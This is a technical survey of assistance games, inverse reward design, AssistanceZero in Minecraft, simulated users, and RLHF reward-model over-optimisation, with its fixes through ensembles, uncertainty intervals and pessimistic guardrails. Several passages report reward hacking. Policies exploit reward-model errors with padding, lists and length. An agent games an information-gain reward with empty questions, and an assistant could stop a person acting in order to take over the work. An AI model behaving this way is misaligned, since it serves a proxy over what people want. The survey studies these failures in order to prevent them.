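In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied many short rounds in which the person sees θ and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. θ may change from round to round. They found efficient learning algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the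 same, which most theorists doubt. The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after each round, which a real assistant often could not. The limit applies to the worst case, so assistants could do much better in games with helpful structure.

### A person who teaches

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do the task as well as they can, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot makes this assumption, behaving that way is not always the person's best choice.

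In one example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to all values of θ between 0 and 1.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each item instead, those two items are worth only 1. But the robot infers that θ is 0.5, since an expert would make one of each only if indifferent, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is now 51, about 4 more than before, although the person's own items are worth 0.02 less.

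The person should make one of each whenever 1 + 50 is more than the total from specialising. If staples are the better item, that total is 92(1 − θ), so making one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.55. An expert would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because the person's preference is usually strong enough for expert behaviour to convey it.

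Teaching made a clearer difference in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered the robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot acted alone from a random position. When the person acted as an expert, they went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that place was. A person acting as a teacher passed through several rewarding places. Across 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features, the robot did better on all three measures after the teacher's routes, even though it used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and interpreted both kinds of route as expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to start teaching, which breaks the robot's assumption that they are acting as experts.

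### Literal and deliberate signals

A robot that interprets every action as expert behaviour can be impossible to redirect, even when the person makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fisac demonstrate this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a task where a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

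Suppose that the person wants the low shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability of 0.25. The person puts a block at the side. An expert building the low shape would always do that. An expert building the tall shape would do it half the time, because either order works. Bayes' rule gives

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

With a probability of 0.4 for the low shape, a second block at the side has an expected reward of 0.8 for the pair, and a block on top has 1.2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put the third block on top, the robot would have ruled out the low shape and completed the tall one with a block at the side, so the person gets the wrong shape whatever they do.

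For a prior of b, the same calculation gives a posterior of at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. Assuming a more reliable person does not raise this limit, because it already applies to a person who never errs. More generally, suppose k actions are equally good for the true goal, and all of them are also among m equally good actions for the only other goal. One such action can then raise the probability of the true goal to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

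The limit disappears if the robot treats the action as a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fisac build this reading up in stages. They start with the literal robot and suppose that it is noisily rational. They then imagine a person who knows how this robot will respond and picks the third block accordingly. With the robot's β set to 1 and the same prior, that person can expect the following rewards:

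| Third block | Person wants the low shape | Person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the low shape should put the block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape should now put it on top. The tie that made the side placement ambiguous is gone. A final robot, which assumes the person acts strategically in this way, concludes from a block at the side that the person wants the low shape, and builds it. If the person is perfectly reliable, the robot's probability that they want the low shape rises to 1 from any prior above zero. If the person is less reliable, it rises to 0.55 for β = 2 and to 0.86 for β = 5, and either value is enough for the robot to build the right shape.

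The imagined literal robot must choose its actions with some noise, because if it always took its best action, it would build the tall shape after either placement, and the person would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution in what they call action-separable games, where each goal has its own best signals, shared with no other goal, and sending one doesn't lower the pair's reward. The block task qualifies because a block at the side is useful for the low shape anyway. The paperclip game does not, because the person at θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to send the better signal, and three actions are too few to give every value of θ its own signal. When a game qualifies, the calculation takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

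They call the resulting robot corrigible, meaning that the person can always steer it to the goal they want. This property is much narrower than accepting shutdown or modification, and it depends on the person intending to signal. If someone who wants the tall shape puts the third block at the side without thinking about the robot, the robot that expects signals builds the wrong shape, while the literal robot builds the right one.

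### A written objective as evidence

A robot can also treat a reward function as evidence of what the person who wrote it wants, instead of as the definition of its task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward function is not a sensible guide to how the robot should treat it.

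The method assumes that designers choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let w be the weights of the reward function Alice really wants, and let φ be the average features of the robot's path when it follows her written reward on the training maps, such as the number of steps on grass. The probability that she would write that reward function is then proportional to

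exp(β × w · φ)

A higher β means a more careful designer. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this formula to get a posterior over w. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and Alice's choice gives no information about the weight on lava. The robot stays as uncertain about that weight as it was before, but becomes less uncertain about the weight on grass.

A robot that maximises average reward under this posterior can still enter the lava. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 (invented numbers), and crossing one square of it saves 4 points. The shortcut is worth +4 on average, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of several reward functions sampled from the posterior. In the worst case here, the shortcut is worth −6, so the robot goes round.

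In simulations on maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. They kept this advantage when they had only 50 raw measurements per square, none of which identified lava directly. The advantage was harder to achieve when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

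The drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer about unfamiliar cases. Their method also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes a good approximation to the true one, and they tested only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

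### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the assistance game to a far larger problem. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person has to build a particular house, and the assistant helps without being shown the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. There are 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. No single action could identify the right one, so the assistant has to keep learning as the house goes up.

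The objective θ is the finished house. The reward is the reduction in the number of blocks left to place or break, so a correct change earns one point and a wrong change loses one. If the assistant gives a block a probability p of being right, placing it has an immediate expected reward of 2p − 1, so the assistant should usually wait until p exceeds one half. It needs little information to dig out a foundation once the person has marked the outline, but much more to add decorations.

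Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy towards actions that led to more reward. The assistant trained with a simulated person, a network that imitated recorded human players. PPO could easily build a house when given the plan, but as an assistant with an unknown goal, it did almost nothing. Its reward was very noisy because it also depended on the person's actions, and even a sensible guess sometimes lost points. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to be wrong, so the assistant learned to avoid both.

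Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, as did extra training to place the right blocks. But the first change means the assistant and the person no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero searches through possible future moves, but to do so it has to know what each move leads to. An assistant does not know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

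- The policy head suggests promising actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

The goal head can handle 10^400 goals without listing them. The reward is a sum over positions, so the program can calculate an action's expected reward from separate probabilities for each position.

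To choose an action, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations:

1. It picks an assistant action, favouring those that have scored well so far, those that the policy head recommends and those that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the human-action head and works out the next state.
3. It calculates the expected reward, weighting each possible goal by its predicted probability.
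4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it has not yet examined, where the value head estimates the rest.
5. It passes the result back up the tree and updates the scores of the actions that led there.

After many simulations, the program tends to choose the action it has tried most often. During training, the network learns to reproduce the search's choices and to predict the rewards that followed, the actual house, and the person's actual moves. An extra training term keeps its predictions about the house from shifting too far towards the most recent examples. In a separate comparison, the assistant built 25% of the house with this term and 18% without it.

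Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

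AssistanceZero did just as well in these tests when it skipped the search and used only its policy head. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from what it learned in training, not from extra computation while helping.

The simulated person used in training affects what the assistant learns, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Those that maximised reward predicted real players' actions badly and built much too fast. One had finished 99% of the house after ten minutes, when real players had finished 80%. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best but finished only 41% in that time. A combination of imitation and search predicted almost as well and finished 75%, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant. The imitation was based entirely on 18 recorded games by five people.

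With this better simulated person, AssistanceZero cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Two assistants modelled on current products saved only about five actions. One predicted what the person would do next, like a code-completion tool. The other was the same model after supervised fine-tuning, or further training to copy an expert human assistant. The comparison is not quite even, because the fine-tuned model had only nine recorded games of the expert to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in as many simulated games as it needed. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show how AssistanceZero compares with it. They point out that raters would find it hard to judge single actions, such as a step to the left.

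Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, once for practice and once in each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned model, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The study balanced the order of the conditions across participants because people get faster with repetition, and participants did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned model's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

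Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the others at that height. Nobody had programmed this response. Breaking a block is strong evidence about θ, and the goal head had learned what it implies about the neighbouring blocks. However, the participants could see the plan on their screens, so they always knew exactly what they wanted, while people who ask for help with an essay or a career decision often don't.

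### From Minecraft to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose the same approach for training language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written task description hidden from the assistant. One language model, ideally trained on real conversations, would play the user. Another would be given θ and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For a programming assistant, θ could be a set of hidden tests. The researchers expect such an assistant to ask questions, because its score would depend on the whole conversation. They also expect less deception, because fooling the user would not improve the judge's score. This assumes that the assistant cannot fool the judge too.

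Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran an experiment close to this proposal. Their simulated users had an intent that the judges could see and the assistant could not. They trained copies of a small model as assistants, varying only the simulated user, and 283 people compared the results. Training with a language model instructed to act like a user produced no measurable improvement, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. The figure rose to 58% when the simulated user was first trained on messages from real conversations, so, as in Minecraft, the assistant improved when its partner behaved like real people. On a benchmark of real requests, the better simulated user helped most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. Using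 a larger model to play the user helped only if that model had been trained on real messages.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that simulated users are hard to avoid because reinforcement learning needs more trial conversations than people can provide. But an agent can learn bad habits from them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent whose reward depended on how much it learned from the user. The simulated user answered any vague question by revealing the next part of its goal, so the agent soon did little but ask whether the user had anything else to add. The researchers had to make the simulated user stricter during training.

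Other methods keep an explicit belief about the user's goal without training the assistant. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prompts a language model to list a few possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to several possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering. In a simulated household task, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

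REVOIR asks fewer questions when the user can correct a wrong answer afterwards, because acting also produces information. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this adjustment, and they tended to ask fewer questions when given more time to think. However, REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and its tests used simulated users. Its scores are a language model's judgements of fit, so they are only a rough substitute for the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

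The formal game assumes that θ is fixed before the conversation starts, but people often work out what they want while they talk. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Their method extracts new candidate goals from the conversation as it develops and ranks them with the help of simulated users. They report that it matches users' intentions better than methods that do not track goals.

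*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a programming assistant to increase the effect of the person's own next actions, instead of inferring the person's goal. The assistant writes the parts it can predict with confidence and leaves the important choices to the person. The method doesn't need a list of possible objectives or a judge who knows the true one, but the paper's experiments cover only competitive programming problems.

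## The case for reward models that measure their doubt and are retrained on new feedback

Training language models in assistance games would mean replacing most of the process that developers use now. A more modest proposal keeps RLHF and fixes two of its weaknesses. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. It also learned from answers that the language model wrote before training changed it, so its scores become less reliable as training goes on. Supporters of this approach want reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, and want developers to retrain them on new comparisons. Developers would decide how to use the uncertainty estimates during training, so the case for this approach does not depend on the language model deferring to anyone.

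### The training loop

One round of RLHF has four steps:

1. The current policy, which here means the language model in training, writes at least two answers to each prompt.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its answers score higher.

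Iterated RLHF repeats the process from the start with the new policy, as Bai and colleagues did when they gathered comparisons of their newest model's answers.

During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty of λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the score of an answer y. Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy writes the answer, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3λ points. Researchers measure how far training has moved the policy by averaging the logarithm over the policy's answers, which gives the KL divergence in nats.

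The penalty slows the policy's movement away from the answers that people compared. It doesn't make the reward model better at scoring new kinds of answer, but new comparisons can.

### Over-optimisation

Past some point in training, a policy's score on the reward model often keeps rising while its answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training favours both kinds. As training pushes harder for high scores, it finds more overrated answers.

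Measuring the effect with people would take a large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure how the gold score changed.

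They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 (invented values), the best n is about 147. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

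Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy must make errors other than ordinary random noise, such as large overestimates of unusual answers. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise normally distributed with the same variance, answers whose proxy score is 4 points above average would have a mean gold score 2 points above average. Half of the apparent gain would be false, but a higher proxy score would still mean a better answer on average.

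How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked this out for a simple model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true score is at most

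σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a policy that knows nothing about the others can't do better than pick the best of these. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by just 38%. When Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, a formula of this shape accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

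The limit assumes that nobody uses information about the scores to choose which answers to compare. Iterated RLHF deliberately breaks this assumption, because after the first round the policy produces more of the answers people preferred in earlier comparisons, and people then compare those. The limit therefore applies to training on one fixed set of comparisons, which gives developers a reason to collect feedback in rounds.

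### What repeated retraining achieves

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of feedback and retraining with a simulated rater, which compared answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even past that point. The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version they tried.

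In one study, training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than training it on only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in each round also improved results. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, even though the reward model was improving. Replacing a bad objective therefore does not always undo the behaviour that a policy learned under it.

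These were very small models, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward models. The number of useful rounds could be quite different for a large model with human raters.

### How a reward model can estimate its doubt

Retraining corrects errors after the policy has started to exploit them, but an estimate of uncertainty might reveal them sooner. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for making such estimates, lists ensembles as the most common. An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ only in their random starting values or in the samples of data they learned from, and the standard deviation of their scores is the estimate of doubt. Full copies take a lot of compute, so many ensembles share one language model and train several small output networks, called heads, on top of it. Dropout gets a similar estimate from a single network, which scores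 the same answer many times with different random parts switched off. The spread of those scores indicates the doubt.

A Bayesian last layer estimates uncertainty with only one pass through the network. The rest of the network turns an answer into a list of features φ, and the last layer computes the score w · φ. The method keeps a normal distribution over the weights w, with covariance matrix Σ, instead of a single best set, so the score has variance φᵀΣφ. Each comparison narrows this distribution in the directions it tests, so the variance is larger for answers with unusual features than for answers with familiar ones. The usual way to find Σ is the Laplace approximation, which calculates it from the curvature of the training loss around the best weights.

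These methods aim to measure epistemic uncertainty. A network can also learn to predict the variance of people's ratings, or their quantiles (90% of ratings fall below the 90% quantile), but these predictions mostly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement between raters. In RewardUQ's tests, the network's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method.

### Avoiding doubtful answers and asking about them

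Suppose that five reward models score answer A at 9, 3, 8, 2 and 8, and answer B at 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and 5.8. A has the higher mean, 6.0 against 5.5, but its standard deviation is 2.9 and B's is 0.2. Which answer training should favour depends on how developers combine the scores:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 5.5 | A |
| Median | 8.0 | 5.5 | A |
| Mean minus half a standard deviation | 4.55 | 5.4 | B |
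| Mean minus half the variance | 1.8 | 5.48 | B |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | 5.2 | B |

The last three rules penalise doubt. If the penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation, B wins once that multiple exceeds about 0.19.

A rule for choosing which answers to show people would pick A based on the same numbers. If we take B's score as 5.5 for every model, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the probability that people prefer A at 97%, 8%, 92%, 3% and 92% for the five models. A person's choice would show which models are wrong. Suppose we weight the five models equally, then use Bayes' rule to update the weights after the choice. If the person prefers B, A's mean score falls from 6.0 to 3.0. If the person prefers A, it rises to 8.1, and A then beats B even after the half-deviation penalty. Developers usually retrain an ensemble on the new choice instead of reweighting it, but for the same purpose.

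A pair to which every model gives a probability of 50% is a poor question, because neither choice would distinguish between the models.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the cautious rules using ensembles of five reward models and a separate gold reward model. In half of the experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, since human raters often disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n sampling, taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance prevented over-optimisation for n up to 12,500. Taking the plain mean did not prevent it when labels were noisy. Using an ensemble improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

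In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it completely. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and the policy ended up noticeably worse. Penalising doubt can therefore be more selective than penalising all change.

A cautious policy stays away from good answers that the reward model doesn't recognise, like the robot that would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Caution also leaves the reward model's errors in place. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) makes this criticism of agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. An agent's world model may, for example, let it walk through a wall. The method generates more predicted sequences where an ensemble of world models disagrees, and a simulated rater picks the more realistic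 of two. After 100,000 labels, the average error on a sliding-tile puzzle was 0.21, compared with 0.42 when the starting points were random. On Sokoban, a box-pushing game, targeted questions improved the original world model, while random questions made it worse.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied targeted questions to RLHF at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, a language model with 9 billion parameters writes sixteen answers, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 heads predicts the rater's choice for every pair, and the rater sees the pair on which the predictions vary most. In one example, the model classifies the sentiment of a comment. The least useful pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful is "positive" and "Neutral." The program updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.

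With fewer than 20,000 choices, this policy did as well as one trained by ordinary RLHF on 200,000. Estimating uncertainty accounts for only part of the gain, because the ordinary version also gathered all its comparisons from the original policy, without updates along the way. In earlier systems, frequent updates had caused performance to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

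They predict that a million choices will eventually achieve what would otherwise take a billion, a 1,000-fold gain, but they get this figure by extending two fitted curves far beyond their data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices and also judged the final policies. The experiment therefore shows how fast the method learns the preferences of one consistent simulated rater. Human raters change their minds and disagree with each other, which could slow the learning considerably.

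Disagreement between reward models is also an imperfect guide to which answers people should be asked to judge. If five models score an answer anywhere from −9 to −2, they disagree a lot, but the policy should avoid the answer whichever score is right. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore focuses on the uncertainties that matter most for improving the policy.

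### A reward model that gives intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces UARM, which builds the penalty for doubt into a popular training algorithm without the extra computation an ensemble needs. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is the answer's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

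One badly overrated answer can distort the advantages of every answer in its group. In Pan and colleagues' example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip and the policy writes four answers. A good, short answer scores 8, while a padded one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the padded answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, which pushes the policy towards padding during training.

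UARM replaces the single score with an interval, in three steps:

1. The reward model learns to predict a series of quantiles of the rating that an answer would get. The training loss is asymmetric. For the 90% quantile, for example, guessing too low is penalised nine times as heavily as guessing too high. The median serves as the score.
2. The quantiles divide the scale into bins that should be equally likely to contain the rating. For any number m, the program can find the narrowest run of m neighbouring bins. For each example in a held-out fifth of the training data, it looks for the smallest m whose narrowest run contains the true rating. It then picks the smallest m that is large enough for 90% of the examples.
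3. For a new answer, the interval is the narrowest run with that number of bins. It is wide when the predicted quantiles are far apart.

This use of held-out data is called conformal prediction. It guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of intervals contain the true rating if the new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

Each interval's width is then converted into a noise variance for that answer. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores leaves an estimate of the real differences between the answers, s². The new advantage is

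s² / (s² + noise variance) × (r − μ) / s

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three (invented values). The padded answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer is still penalized (its advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22) because μ is still the ordinary mean, which the padded answer has pulled up. The printed conversion from width to noise also seems wrong. It uses the interval's full width, but for a normal distribution it should use half, so the noise variance comes out four times too large.

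Pan and colleagues compared UARM with twelve other ways of estimating uncertainty on three sets of rated answers. Each method picked the half of the test answers about which it was most certain, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in those answers' ratings the model's scores explained:

| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
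|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best of the twelve | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on every dataset, though its lead over the best alternative was small on the first two. On the third, it cut the mean squared error from 0.042 to 0.013. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. But they don't train a policy in their experiments, and they leave tests within RLHF to future work. Those tests matter because the guarantee no longer applies once a policy in training moves away from the distribution of the held-out data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

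### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Ensembles and intervals are useful only if doubt is high where the errors are. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that doubt is often low there. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on human comparisons, which gave them 25 reward models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

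Ensembles worked better when their reward models had different pretraining. In a task about summarising Reddit posts, the best-of-n summaries chosen by an ensemble of five differently pretrained models beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85% for a single reward model. In contrast to Coste and colleagues' findings, cautious rules for combining the models' scores were usually no better than the plain mean.

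Even the most varied ensembles rewarded some bad habits. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the human comparisons, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

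Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate doubt well near their training data, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on inputs far from it. They warn that dropout may fail in the same way, and so may epistemic neural networks, the type of ensemble Asghari and colleagues used.

Suppose each model's score is the true score plus a shared error b and an individual error. If b is 3 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 100 models has a random error of only about 0.2, but it still overrates the answer by 3. The spread of the scores reflects only the individual errors, so it does not reveal b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that is best for the models' average score, including any bias they share.

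Neither use of uncertainty corrects an error that every model in the ensemble shares. If all the models overrate an answer equally, a penalty for disagreement doesn't affect it, and a rule that selects comparisons by disagreement gives no reason to ask people about it. New comparisons can reveal the error because people judge the answers independently of the ensemble's predictions. Retraining therefore does more to correct shared errors than measuring doubt does, and developers would be wise to choose some comparisons at random. This still requires that raters notice the fault and see some answers without it. For example, if every answer is a list, raters' choices can't show that they dislike lists.

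### Predictors that assume the worst plausible case

An ensemble contains only the few hypotheses its training runs happened to reach. A more ambitious system would consider every hypothesis that remains plausible and hold back if any of them predicts serious harm.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent of this kind. The agent has a posterior over world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose five models have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%, and only the fourth predicts that an action will cause a disaster. With a threshold of 80%, the agent considers the first three models and goes ahead. With a threshold of 95%, it also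 considers the fourth and avoids the action.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who can be a person. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's expected reward under those models exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds for a very broad class of events, and the designers don't need to list the ones they fear. The mentor could still cause such an event, and after that the guarantee no longer covers that event.

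Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed a guardrail that checks another system's actions. Four of the authors, including Bengio, work at LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal that Bengio founded. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right about a danger. Listening only to the most worried member would be safe, but that member's theory may be very implausible. The guardrail therefore looks for the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm:

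| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

In this invented case, the average predicted chance of harm is 8.7%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used the average. Theory 2 has the highest product, so the cautious estimate is 90%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

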